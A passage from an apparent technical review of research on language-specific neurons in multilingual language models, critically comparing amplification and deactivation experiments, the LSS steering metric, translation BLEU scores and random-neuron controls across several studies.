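| SeaLLMs-v3 1.5B | 99% | 91% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 96% | 70% |

Amplifying always-active neurons can severely damage translation, although on these numbers alone it looks only somewhat less effective than amplifying language-specific neurons. In SeaLLMs-v3 1.5B, amplifying the always-active neurons for French reaches 100%, but the same setting lowers the model's English-to-French BLEU score from 23.58 to 0.16.

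### How LSS can be high when the output is bad

Because LSS only compares two answers, it can rise when both have become improbable, as long as the source-language answer has lost more.

The paper works through one example, the sentence "Madrid is the capital city of". Without intervention, the model gives "Spain" a probability of 76%. Amplifying the Chinese neurons cuts this to 0.05%, but the first piece of the Chinese answer rises only from 4,053rd place among the possible next tokens to 149th, so the model is now unlikely to give either answer. With French neurons, "Espagne" rises from 159th place to 39th while "Spain" stays first at 31%, so a model that always picks the top token would still answer in English. "Spain" keeps first place in six of the 14 target languages. Turkish works much better, with the first piece of "İspanya" rising from 74,129th place to third, just ahead of "Spain".

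Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?*, found the same gap between probabilities and written text. They selected neurons by average precision, fixed their activations at the target-language medians, and used chat models with prompts that named the language. When the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model summarised Japanese news, the intervention mostly raised Japanese tokens in the next-token ranking, but 98% of the summaries were still in the wrong language, compared with 100% before. Many of these would probably have counted as successes under LSS. The result depends on the model, since the wrong-language rate for the multilingual BLOOMZ fell from 85% to 46% on the same task.

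Comparing amplification with deactivation reveals a second problem. If a set of neurons promotes French, raising it should favour French and lowering it should not. The next table gives LSS scores for Qwen2.5-0.5B on Indonesian sentences, with pmax as "raised" and =10p as "lowered".

| Target language | LAPE raised | LAPE lowered | Always-active raised | Always-active lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
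| English | 99% | 34% | 96% | 93% |
| French | 100% | 8% | 93% | 74% |
| Vietnamese | 100% | 19% | 90% | 59% |
| Russian | 100% | 1% | 93% | 37% |
| Thai | 100% | 1% | 95% | 5% |

LAPE neurons pass this check in every row. Always-active neurons fail it almost completely for English, because the model shifts towards English whether their activations are raised or lowered. The 96% score for amplifying them is therefore poor evidence of steering.

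Answer length may explain much of this, because the paper's formula for LSS does not correct for it. In the Madrid example, "Spain" is a single token, while the Tamil answer is about eleven. If an intervention damaged the model so that every correct token became half as likely, the English answer would also become half as likely, but the Tamil answer would become about 2,000 times less likely. LSS would then show a shift from Tamil to English even though nothing had promoted English.

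The Tamil scores fit this account. When Qwen2.5-0.5B is given Tamil input, lowering the always-active neurons of any of the other 14 languages produces an LSS of at least 98% towards that language. From English to Tamil, lowering either kind of Tamil neuron gives an LSS of 0%. LSS is therefore most convincing when the target answer is the longer one, because general damage would lower the score.

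### Knowledge and reasoning

In the second stage, the researchers mainly used pmax. They tested the models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Include-lite draws on academic and professional exams and includes regional knowledge. XWinograd asks which noun an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and XCOPA asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, with LAPE neurons, from the worst of the six models to the best.

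| Test | Neurons of the language in use | Neurons of other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Include-lite | +0.16 to +1.02 | −1.03 to +0.54 |
| XWinograd | −0.76 to +1.27 | −7.19 to −3.38 |
| XCOPA | −0.44 to +0.13 | −5.98 to −1.43 |

Self-intervention is close to harmless on all three tests, with 12 of the 18 averages slightly positive. It is much less clear whether it helps. Rahmanisa and colleagues report gains of up to 10% for single languages, but some of the single-language test sets are small. Judging by the accuracies, the French set in XWinograd has 83 questions, so one changed answer moves the score by 1.2 points.

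They also point to gains on XCOPA for languages with little training data, such as Quechua and Estonian, especially in SeaLLMs. Each XCOPA question has two options, so guessing would score about 50%, and without intervention the two SeaLLMs models score between 50.0% and 51.2% on both languages. With 500 questions, guessing has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a model that can't do the task at all could easily gain or lose a point or two when an intervention changes its guesses.

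The losses from cross-intervention are better supported. They appear in all six models on both reasoning tests, and an average drop of 7 points is large when chance accuracy is 50% and the models start between about 57% and 87%. English is an exception to the usual pattern. Amplifying English neurons lowers XWinograd accuracy in every model, so the researchers suggest that these neurons take part in reasoning rather than in handling language.

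Amplifying always-active neurons generally lowered accuracy for the language in use as well as for others. The researchers tested this only in the three small models.

### Perplexity

Amplifying a language's own LAPE neurons modestly lowered perplexity in most languages, meaning the models predicted text in that language slightly better. Amplifying another language's neurons usually made prediction worse. A close relationship between the languages did not reliably prevent this. Amplifying Malay neurons did not lower perplexity on Indonesian, or vice versa, while amplifying French neurons could lower it on English.

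With always-active neurons, cross-intervention raised perplexity more than it did with LAPE neurons. In self-intervention, Rahmanisa and colleagues write, these neurons "barely" reduced it.

The always-active sets of many languages are similar in size. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 6,153 always-active neurons for French, 6,036 for Portuguese and 6,318 for Indonesian. If only the number of amplified neurons mattered, amplifying always-active Portuguese neurons on French text (cross-intervention) should do about as much harm as amplifying the French ones (self-intervention). Cross-intervention does more harm, so the particular neurons, or how far their values move, must matter as well. This also suggests that always-active sets are less interchangeable between languages than one might expect from their large overlap.

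Amplifying always-active French neurons has little effect on perplexity for French text, yet translation into French collapses. One possible reason is that the intervention also covers the English prompt, so the model may process the source sentence incorrectly. Another is that the model must continue from its own output when translating, so early errors can lead to more. Amplifying the neurons only after the prompt would help to distinguish between these explanations.

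### Translation with language-specific neurons

For translation out of English, Rahmanisa and colleagues used two kinds of prompt. One named the output language. The other contained only the phrase "into the target language", so amplification had to indicate which language to use.

The main results table has 16 rows instead of 17, and a second table in the appendix shows that four of them are mislabelled. The row labelled Haitian Creole contains the scores for Thai, the Thai row those for Turkish, the Turkish row those for Vietnamese, and the Vietnamese row those for Chinese. The Haitian Creole scores are missing. The figures below use the corrected labels.

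| Model and output language | Language named: before → after | Language not named: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Indonesian | 21.29 → 23.44 | 1.13 → 25.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Vietnamese | 23.58 → 28.31 | 0.74 → 26.00 |
| SeaLLMs-v3 7B, French | 30.47 → 29.11 | 0.32 → 25.01 |
| Gemma 2 9B, French | 41.90 → 37.71 | 0.57 → 4.54 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Indonesian | 17.89 → 16.29 | 0.29 → 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Malay | 16.13 → 15.89 | 1.01 → 0.63 |

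Amplification can greatly improve translation when the prompt doesn't name the target language. Amplifying 56 Indonesian neurons in Qwen2.5-7B raises the translation score from 1.13 to 25.01, which is higher than the score with an instruction to translate into Indonesian and no amplification. The model could already translate into Indonesian when told to, so the rise doesn't mean that its Indonesian improved, only that amplification took the place of the missing instruction.

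The method also fails in some cases. It barely changes the Indonesian score in Gemma 2 9B and lowers the Malay score in Qwen2.5-7B. Sample outputs from Qwen2.5-0.5B suggest a reason for the Malay result. When Malay neurons are amplified, the model labels its answer as Indonesian and writes in Indonesian. When Swahili or Haitian Creole neurons are amplified, it labels the answer as Yoruba. The sample without intervention is in Russian, which would explain why the Russian score in this model starts at an unusually high 5.22 and drops to 4.28 after amplification.

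The researchers count low-resource languages among the successes, and the scores do rise. For Swahili, SeaLLMs-v3 7B's BLEU score goes from 0.36 to 1.95. But translations that score below 2 are still not usable, and the Swahili samples from Qwen2.5-0.5B repeat the same syllables with or without amplification.

Prompts that name the language give a fairer test of whether amplification damages the text, because the model's output without amplification is already good enough for a drop in quality to show. BLEU falls in 66 of the 96 combinations of model and language. Most of the changes are small, but Gemma 2 9B loses 4.2 points on French and 6.0 on Vietnamese. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, does best, with gains in 11 of 16 languages and no loss above half a point.

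When LAPE neurons are amplified for French, two of the six models improve, by 0.08 and 0.21 points, and the other four lose between 0.16 and 4.19 points. The two that improve are also the only ones with usable French scores for always-active neurons, so comparing the two kinds of neuron on French makes LAPE amplification look less harmful than it is across all six models.

Asked to translate a sentence about Stanford scientists and a new diagnostic tool into Malay, Qwen2.5-0.5B with amplified Malay neurons instead wrote a fluent sentence about a tenth-grade class in Jakarta. Perplexity might not reveal this error. In the French sample, amplification improved the translation by correcting the Stanford institution from a faculty of science to a faculty of medicine.

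### Translation with always-active neurons

With always-active neurons, nothing comparable survives. The table compares the two kinds of neuron under pmax, with prompts that name the language.

| Model and output language | LAPE: before → after | Always-active: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, French | 13.93 → 14.01 | 14.02 → 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Portuguese | 13.98 → 14.39 | 13.76 → 0.07 |
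| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Vietnamese | 10.71 → 10.81 | 12.74 → 0.06 |
| SeaLLMs-v3 1.5B, French | 18.23 → 18.44 | 23.58 → 0.16 |
| SeaLLMs-v3 1.5B, Indonesian | 20.46 → 19.82 | 22.06 → 0.14 |
| SeaLLMs-v3 1.5B, Vietnamese | 18.12 → 18.20 | 22.37 → 1.42 |

With always-active neurons amplified, the highest score for any of the three small models in any of the 17 languages is 1.42, for Vietnamese. All the other scores in this condition are 0.35 or lower.

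The scores before intervention should match between the two columns, since the model and the type of prompt are the same. In Qwen2.5-0.5B they nearly do for French and Portuguese. In SeaLLMs-v3 1.5B they differ by 5 points for French and by almost 10 for Portuguese (12.19 in one table and 21.99 in the other). Some detail of the procedure must have changed between the runs. One possibility is how the researchers handled the explanatory notes that these models often add after a translation, since scoring the notes as part of the output would lower BLEU. Differences of this size would matter a lot if the effect were 2 or 3 points, but they can't account for a fall from 22 to nearly zero.

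Gemma 2 2B provides weaker evidence of the collapse than it seems to. According to the caption, its scores also come from prompts that name the language, but the values before intervention are identical to those in the table for prompts that don't. For French, the listed starting score is 0.76, when it should be around 26. The score after amplification is 0.15, which is very poor for either prompt, but with such a low starting score there was hardly any quality to lose. The clean evidence for the collapse therefore comes from two small models with the same architecture.

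The paper includes no samples of the broken translations, so they could be gibberish or just in the wrong language. The BLEU scores weakly suggest gibberish. Without intervention, and with a prompt that doesn't name the language, the same two models score 0.52 and 1.43 for French, presumably because names and numbers still match the reference when the rest is in Russian or English. Always-active amplification lowers these scores to 0.13 and 0.16, perhaps because the output no longer contains even the names. BLEU is too erratic at such low values for this to be more than a guess.

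### Kind of neuron or number of neurons

Rahmanisa and colleagues conclude that LAPE neurons do better because they are more language-specific. Their experiment can't establish this for text quality, because the two selection rules also pick very different numbers of neurons. For French in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the sets contain 220 and 6,153 neurons, and the gap is wide for all 18 languages in every model except Gemma 2 9B.

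| Model | Smallest and largest LAPE set | Smallest and largest always-active set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 114 to 1,426 | 3,653 to 19,088 |
| SeaLLMs-v3 1.5B | 97 to 897 | 13,838 to 27,403 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 65 to 1,644 | 3,995 to 21,817 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30 to 1,085 | 2,759 to 19,088 |
| SeaLLMs-v3 7B | 49 to 354 | 8,450 to 14,465 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 to 550 | 6 to 120 |

Only the three small models have results for both kinds of neurons, and in each of them the largest LAPE set is less than half the size of the smallest always-active set. No comparison within the data therefore holds set size constant. Since the combined push grows with the number of neurons, size alone might be enough to ruin the translations.

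Comparing languages within a model doesn't solve the problem, because the BLEU scores are too close to zero, either before or after amplification, to show whether a larger set does more harm. The ratio between the two sets varies widely, from about 9 for Chinese in Qwen2.5-0.5B to 143 for English in SeaLLMs-v3 1.5B, so languages with smaller ratios might show less damage. But Chinese and Quechua, which have the lowest ratios in Qwen2.5-0.5B, start with BLEU scores of 0.12 and 0.39, and the languages with respectable starting scores all end up near zero.

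The natural experiment that Gemma 2 9B seems to offer depends on suspicious counts of always-active neurons. The rule finds only 6 for English in this model, compared with 3,995 in the smaller Gemma and thousands in every other model. The difference could come from a real property of the model or from a change in how the researchers computed the activations. The Tamil counts for the two Qwen models are also identical, at 19,088, which looks like a copying error. Anyone running the experiment should recount the neurons first.

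The missing random control would have amplified 6,153 random neurons in Qwen2.5-0.5B, matched to the always-active neurons by layer and by the norm of the combined change they produce. If French translation had still worked, the collapse would have to come from something particular to always-active neurons. If translation had collapsed here too, there would be little reason to think always-active neurons are special.

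It is also unclear how amplification strength affects translation with always-active neurons, because all of those scores come from pmax. The median is a weaker setting, and in the LSS tests it often steers always-active neurons at least as well. The model might still produce usable text at the median, or at a fraction of it, even when the full set is amplified.

Set size is a much weaker explanation for the difference in steering. The shift from English to Tamil is the hardest test in the LSS data. The Tamil answer is much longer than the English one, so general damage counts against success. Under pmax, amplifying LAPE neurons produces this shift on 99% of questions in Qwen2.5-0.5B, 97% in Gemma 2 2B and 99% in SeaLLMs-v3 1.5B. Amplifying always-active neurons produces it on 11%, 3% and 19%, although their Tamil sets are 18 to 60 times as large. Amplifying more neurons doesn't make up for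 amplifying less specific ones when the aim is to favour Tamil.

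## Deactivation experiments with random controls

Rahmanisa and colleagues didn't amplify random neurons, so the best evidence about random neurons comes from studies that switch neurons off. Several teams have set selected neurons to zero and then done the same to randomly chosen neurons.

These results apply only partly to amplification. Setting a gate to zero changes the layer's output by −aᵢuᵢvᵢ, so it can only remove what the neuron was already adding. If the gate is at −0.1, setting it to zero changes it by 0.1, while holding it at 2 changes it by 21 times as much and adds something new to the residual stream. Most randomly drawn neurons are idle at any given token, so deactivating them has little effect. Deactivating an always-active neuron, however, can be a larger change than amplifying it. In the earlier example, the always-active neuron's gate changes by 1.0 when set to zero, but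 by only 0.4 under patched max.

### Neurons that are active in every language

Wang and colleagues ran their main experiment on BLOOMZ-7B, a multilingual model that follows instructions. They used XNLI, a test in which the model uses a premise to classify a second statement as true, false or inconclusive. For each test item, they grouped the neurons by which languages activated them at the last token, then set one group at a time to zero. The table shows accuracy in percent.

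| Neurons switched off | Share of all neurons | English | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 53.8 | 41.8 | 51.1 |
| Active in all ten languages | 9.85% | 16.7 | 3.5 | 14.5 |
| Active in some languages | 10.30% | 52.9 | 40.4 | 50.0 |
| Active in one language | 3.12% | 53.7 | 41.7 | 49.3 |
| Random | 15% | 53.1 | 41.8 | 50.4 |
| Random | 25% | 52.6 | 41.7 | 49.7 |
| Random | 75% | 36.0 | 28.7 | 32.9 |

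Guessing among three labels would give about 33% accuracy, so at 3.5% the model has almost certainly stopped giving valid answers in German, rather than just reasoning badly.

The number of neurons can't explain this collapse, because larger random sets do no harm, but the size of the change in activations might. Every neuron in the first group is on at the last token, while about 77% of all neurons are off there in all ten languages. In a random 25% of the model's neurons, those that are on in at least one language therefore make up only about 6% of the model's total.

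A random 25% of neurons includes, on average, a quarter of the always-active neurons (those active in all ten languages), yet deactivating the set has almost no effect. A random 75% includes three quarters of them, and German accuracy is still 28.7% after deactivation. The model depends on the always-active neurons as a group but can function without many of them.

Random deactivation is more harmful in the chat version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Deactivating a random 5% of neurons lowers English accuracy only from 59.1% to 58.7%, but deactivating a random 25% lowers it to 46.1%. Deactivating the 22.42% of neurons that are active in all ten languages again does far more harm, lowering accuracy to 3.0%.

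### Why a model can lose a random quarter of its neurons

Switching off random neurons has little effect partly because some of them are idle. Many neurons also contribute to the same result, so those that remain can still produce roughly the right output.

We can estimate how far this goes. Let tᵢ be the vector that neuron i adds, and S the sum of all these vectors in a layer. If we switch off each neuron with probability p, the layer's output is on average (1 − p)S. It is shorter than before but points the same way, and the next normalisation step can partly make up for the lost length. Individual draws differ from this average by a random error. Relative to the remaining output, the typical size of that error is

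√(p / (1 − p)) × √(|t₁|² + |t₂|² + …) / |S|

If the neurons' vectors point in unrelated directions, the second factor is about 1. The error is then 10% of the remaining output when we remove 1% of the neurons, 58% when we remove a quarter and 173% when we remove three quarters. If the vectors tend to point the same way, the second factor is smaller and so is the error.

The estimate doesn't apply to removing all the always-active neurons, because that takes out one systematic part of the sum rather than a random sample of it. The estimate is also unreliable when a few vectors are much longer than the rest. Removing random neurons then does little harm unless the sample includes the ones with long vectors, in which case it does a lot.

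### An exception in Russian

Wang and colleagues conclude that random deactivation has minimal impact, but the results of their second task don't fit that conclusion. In this task, which they call cross-lingual knowledge editing, the model reads an invented fact in English and answers a question about it in another language.

| Neurons switched off | English | German | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
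| None | 96.2 | 55.1 | 30.6 | 33.4 |
| Active in one language (4.87%) | 96.1 | 54.4 | 30.4 | 28.5 |
| Random 5% | 96.1 | 46.9 | 0.8 | 10.1 |
| Random 15% | 94.8 | 47.1 | 0.8 | 11.1 |
| Random 25% | 91.5 | 46.8 | 1.1 | 12.1 |
| Active in all ten languages (8.69%) | 11.0 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 2.9 |

Deactivating a random 5% of neurons reduces the Russian score to almost zero, which the researchers don't discuss. If the deactivation were the cause, deactivating 25% should lower scores further, but outside English they hardly change between 5% and 25%. This suggests that something else differed between the runs, such as the prompt or the scoring.

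The losses look like those of a model answering in the wrong language. A model that copies a name from the English text will often be right in German, where the spelling is the same, but almost never in Russian, which uses another alphabet. Random deactivation or a change in the set-up could have caused such copying. The table has one result for each set size, so the obvious next step would be to repeat the test with new random draws.

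### Language-specific neurons and free text

Tang and colleagues switched off language-specific neurons, identified with LAPE, in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. They compared the scores GPT-4 gave the model's answers to everyday questions and found that these neurons strongly affected the quality of the answers.

| Language of the questions | None off | Random off | Another language's off (average of five) | The same language's off |
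|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 3.60 | 2.46 |
| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 3.22 | 2.50 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.70 | 2.01 |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 3.30 | 2.74 |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 3.49 | 2.84 |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 2.63 | 1.84 |

Deactivating random neurons raises three scores and lowers three, and the average change is almost zero. Deactivating the neurons specific to a language, which make up less than 0.3% of the model, lowers scores by 1.39 points on average.

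Switching off another language's neurons lowers a language's score by 0.63 points on average, and all 30 such combinations score below the unaltered model. LAPE neurons are therefore not cleanly separated by language. The overlap is greatest between French and Spanish. Switching off French neurons lowers the Spanish score to 2.29, nearly as far as switching off Spanish neurons does.

One sample prompt, written in simplified Chinese characters, is to describe standing on top of Mount Everest. With its Chinese neurons deactivated, the model uses traditional characters, inserts a sentence in English and spells parts of the mountain's name in Latin letters. It still answers the prompt, so it has kept the meaning but partly lost the ability to write in simplified Chinese.

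### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Wang and colleagues find that switching off language-specific neurons has almost no effect, whereas Tang and colleagues find that it ruins the generated text. The choice of model is unlikely to explain the difference, because Wang and colleagues get the same null result in Llama 2, and Tang and colleagues find that LAPE neurons affect perplexity in BLOOM, the model from which BLOOMZ derives.

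The two teams define "specific" differently. Wang and colleagues require only that a neuron be on in one language and off in the other nine at a single token, which can happen by chance if its activation is near zero. LAPE requires a neuron to activate more often in particular languages across millions of tokens.

The 3.12% in the first study also covers the language-specific neurons of all ten languages. On a German item, only the German-specific ones are active at the last token, perhaps 0.3% of the model's neurons, and the others were already inactive before the intervention.

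The tasks also differ. XNLI needs a one-word label, and the prompt Wang and colleagues give is in English, so the model may not have to write any German. Answering an everyday question takes many words, so errors have more room to build up.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* supports this explanation. The researchers selected LAPE neurons in Llama-3.1-8B from a large text sample, as Tang and colleagues did, but tested them on multiple-choice reading questions. Replacing the activations of a language's neurons with their average values in other languages lowered accuracy in that language by only 2.75 percentage points. The selection method alone therefore can't explain why results differ. Language-specific neurons seem to matter more for writing a language than for choosing an answer in it.

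### Random controls by layer

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, compared selected neurons with an equal number of random ones. They used two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Vicuna and Mistral, and counted any row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, including those in attention. They estimated how much each layer's output would change without a given neuron. They classed a neuron as specific to French if this change exceeded a threshold on every French document in the sample.

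Switching off about 0.13% of the neurons left the models unable to summarise news. The table gives average ROUGE-L scores across French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. ROUGE-L measures overlap with a human summary on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | None off | Random off | Selected off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 26.6 | 26.7 | 0.37 |
| Mistral | 25.8 | 25.7 | 0.21 |

It is less clear that the selected neurons are specific to a language. Like the always-active rule, this selection rule doesn't test whether a French neuron matters equally in English. Some of the selected neurons seem to serve general functions. When the researchers switched off the attention neurons selected for other languages in Vicuna's middle layers, accuracy on English commonsense questions fell from 57.8% to 33.7%, while the average loss in the other languages was only 9.2 points.

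Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model reasons in English in its middle layers. We would also expect this result if the sets contain neurons that every language needs. The researchers checked for such neurons in Mistral by sparing those that the rule had selected for every language, 0.02% of the model. Accuracy on school maths in languages other than English still fell from 26.3% to 18.7%. But this test did not deactivate the attention neurons in the middle layers, and deactivating those neurons did the most damage to English in Vicuna.

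The team also varied the location of the random neurons. No random set changed average accuracy or ROUGE-L by more than 1.8 points on reading comprehension, commonsense questions or summarisation, in English or in the other languages. Only Mistral's score on English maths changed by more than this.

| Neurons switched off in Mistral | English maths accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 46.0% |
| Random, all layers | 45.2% |
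| Random, attention in the middle layers | 40.8% |
| Random, middle layers | 39.2% |
| Selected for other languages, middle layers | 38.2% |

Deactivating random neurons in the middle layers harms English performance almost as much as deactivating the selected ones. Zhao and colleagues see this as evidence that the middle layers do the reasoning. However, they define the middle as 23 of Mistral's 32 layers, so a random set drawn from the whole model should also have about 70% of its neurons there. Deactivating that set lowers the score by only 0.8 points. The test has 250 problems, which gives each score a standard error of about 3 points. Chance could explain much of the difference between the two random sets, either in which neurons the researchers drew or in which problems the model got right.

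### A few critical units

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) repeated their random draws 100 times in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*. They switched off values in the up-projection, the matrix that produces the factor uᵢ, so each value corresponds to one feed-forward neuron. The table gives the mean perplexity on English Wikipedia text and, for the larger sets, the standard deviation across draws.

| Model | None off | 10 random | 100 random | 1,000 random |
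|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.4 ± 0.1 | 20.5 ± 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 17.9 | 17.9 | 18.3 ± 1.2 | 113 ± 191 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 13.5 | 13.5 | 13.8 ± 1.0 | 24.7 ± 19.0 |

In all three models, 1,000 neurons are less than 1% of the feed-forward total. The mean perplexity of 113, with a standard deviation of 191, implies that a minority of draws caused most of the increase. If every draw were either harmless, with a perplexity of about 20, or harmful, then about one in five would be harmful, with a perplexity of around 500. A researcher who tested a single random draw could easily get a harmless one and conclude that random neurons never matter.

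In their main experiment, Qin and colleagues look for the units that cause such failures. They add noise to the model's input 100 times and rank units by how much their activations change. They then switch off units from the top of the list until perplexity on a short text has risen at least tenfold. In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, this took between 3 and 45 units. Switching off three units raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct from 18 to 1.76 million, and switching off seven raised that of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from 5.4 to 3.9 million. The Llama model then answered simple questions with rows of backslashes.

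No single unit causes this collapse in the two models where the team tested every combination. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has four critical units. Switching off any one of them leaves perplexity between 18.1 and 18.5, and switching off any three raises it to at most 24.9. Switching off all four raises it to 1.6 million. The model can largely compensate as long as one of the four remains.

Most of these units lie in the down-projection, the last matrix of a feed-forward layer. The researchers treat the layer's three matrices separately, so a unit there is most likely one entry of the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream, not a neuron in the sense of the other studies. Every neuron in the layer contributes to that entry, so amplifying thousands of neurons at once could distort it, though this is a conjecture.

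The units in the other two matrices are closer to what other researchers call neurons. Switching off the ten highest-ranked units there raises perplexity from 18 to 40 in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and from 18 to 74 in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, whereas switching off ten random neurons has no visible effect. So a model usually still works without a small random set of neurons, but not without the always-active neurons as a group or certain small combinations of units.

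### Selecting neurons by their effect

A neuron's activity may be a poor guide to whether it matters. Le and Li tested this in CRANE by comparing their selection of neurons with LAPE neurons and random ones. They switched off each set in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and measured percentage accuracy on a multiple-choice test in the same language.

| Neurons switched off | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
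|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| LAPE | 45.8 | 34.1 | 38.3 |
| CRANE | 34.8 | 33.1 | 22.3 |
| Random | 42.5 | 31.7 | 36.0 |

CRANE's Vietnamese neurons clearly matter, because without them the model does no better than guessing among four options on Vietnamese questions. Switching them off also lowers English accuracy from 45.8% to 35.2%, so they are not exclusive to Vietnamese. For Chinese, switching off the neurons CRANE selects does less harm than switching off a random selection, so the method doesn't work reliably even with only three languages.

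In all three languages, deactivating random neurons does more harm than deactivating LAPE neurons. One reason may be that LAPE discards neurons that are active in every language, while a random draw includes some of them. If the model depends most on those neurons, deactivating a LAPE set should do less harm than deactivating a random set of the same size.

Le and Li's results on free text conflict with those of Tang and colleagues. Switching off random neurons lowers the judge's score for English answers from 3.23 to 2.10, whereas switching off Chinese LAPE neurons raises the score for Chinese answers from 2.37 to 2.67. The scores are multiples of 1/70, which implies 70 questions per language, so a change of 0.3 may be noise, but a drop of more than a point probably isn't. The conflict may arise because a model with 7 billion parameters has less redundancy than one with 70 billion. Switching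 off Chinese LAPE neurons also makes little difference in the chat version, where the score goes from 6.83 to 6.73, so low starting scores don't explain the lack of a LAPE effect.

Many LAPE neurons may have little effect. One experiment in Llama-3.1-8B set neurons to their average values in other languages and measured how much this raised the negative log-likelihood of text in the neurons' own language. The average increase was 0.265 for neurons that both LAPE and the distribution method select, and 0.103 for neurons that only LAPE selects, although the second group is more than three times as large.

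### Moving the same neurons up instead of down

Qin and colleagues also multiplied the activations of their critical units by different factors, which allows a direct comparison of deactivation and amplification. The table shows the resulting perplexity.

| Activation multiplied by | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (7 units) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (3 units) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.5 | 8.0 |
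| 0.5 | 6.1 | 9.9 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |
| 5 | 1,296 | 12.5 |

Both models collapse when the units are switched off, but amplifying the units fivefold multiplies perplexity by more than 200 in the first model and by only about 1.6 in the second. The harm from switching a unit off therefore poorly predicts the harm from amplifying it. Reversing the sign of the activations also does far less damage than removing them, so the size of the activations seems to matter more than their sign in these models.

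*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* comes closest to testing amplification of random neurons, using a matched shift. In Llama-3.1-8B, shifting the language-specific neurons by 1.6 to 2.2 standard deviations raised the negative log-likelihood in their own language by 1.198, which more than triples perplexity. Over three random draws, shifting the matched neurons raised it by 0.013, or about 1% in perplexity, and harmed other languages as much as the target language. In SmolLM3-3B, the increases were 1.395 for language-specific neurons and 0.010 for matched random neurons.

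However, matching standard deviations doesn't match the overall size of the change in activations, because a neuron whose activation hardly varies will hardly change. The sets are also small, averaging about 425 neurons per language, compared with 6,153 in the always-active French set of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The control is therefore weak evidence of what amplifying that many random neurons would do.

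## Does targeted steering leave the text intact?

Rahmanisa and colleagues found that amplifying LAPE neurons usually reduces translation quality only slightly. Other teams have steered models as they wrote free text, summaries and answers to questions. Separating three outcomes resolves the apparent contradictions in their results: whether the model writes in the target language, whether it writes fluently, and whether it keeps the meaning that the prompt calls for. None of these guarantees the others. For example, the sentence about a class in Jakarta was fluent but had nothing to do with Stanford scientists.

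### The first steering results, from 2024

Llama 2 often answers in English when the question is in another language. To try to correct this, Tang and colleagues amplified the LAPE neurons for the question's language in the 70-billion-parameter model. They used the same 70 everyday questions as in their deactivation test, and GPT-4 again judged the answers.

| Language | Answers in the right language: before → after | Judged quality: before → after |
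|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 87% → 99% | 4.30 → 4.57 |
| French | 73% → 90% | 4.19 → 4.35 |
| Spanish | 81% → 93% | 3.51 → 4.02 |
| Vietnamese | 60% → 97% | 3.70 → 3.57 |
| Indonesian | 40% → 99% | 4.16 → 4.28 |
| Japanese | 79% → 100% | 2.86 → 2.91 |

Steering clearly changes the language, but much effect on quality is hard to see. Scores rise in five languages and fall in Vietnamese. Switching off random neurons in the same model moved scores by as much as 0.26, and only the gains in Spanish and, barely, Chinese are larger than that.

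The quality scores also mix answers in different languages. Before steering, 60% of the answers to Indonesian questions were in other languages, presumably mostly English, which Llama 2 writes best. If GPT-4 marked those answers down for their language, switching nearly all of them to Indonesian should have raised the score by more than 0.12, unless the Indonesian was poor. If GPT-4 ignored the language, the steered Indonesian is about as good as the mixture it replaced. Separate scores for each answer language would distinguish these possibilities.

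Tang and colleagues also give one example of steering across languages. They asked a question in Spanish, switched off the Spanish neurons and raised the activation of the Chinese ones. The model replied with sensible advice on time management in fluent Chinese, except for the first word, which was the English "Time".

Kojima and colleagues fixed the activations of 2,000 neurons at their median values for the target language while each model generated short texts from an empty prompt. The table shows the results averaged over six languages.

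| Model | Share of units changed | Texts in the target language: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| XGLM-564M | 0.90% | 9.3% → 88.3% |
| XGLM-2.9B | 0.23% | 8.5% → 71.5% |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.90% | 12.0% → 85.2% |
| BLOOM-3B | 0.29% | 12.2% → 86.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.15% | 14.5% → 35.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.09% | 12.2% → 22.0% |

Llama 2's weak response seems more likely to come from its training data than from the smaller share of its units that were changed. About 90% of its training text was English, while XGLM and BLOOM were trained on a deliberate mix of languages. The share of units changed is a less likely reason because BLOOM-3B responds as well as BLOOM-560M, even though its share was only a third as large.

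The 1,000 units that this method lowers can affect the output language more than the 1,000 it raises. In BLOOM-1.7B, fixing only the units that rise on Chinese produced Chinese 1% of the time, compared with 89% when fixing only those that drop. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification*, from September 2026, similarly reports that English neurons with negative activations, which LAPE misses, can act as triggers for controlling the output language.

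### Text that only looks like the target language

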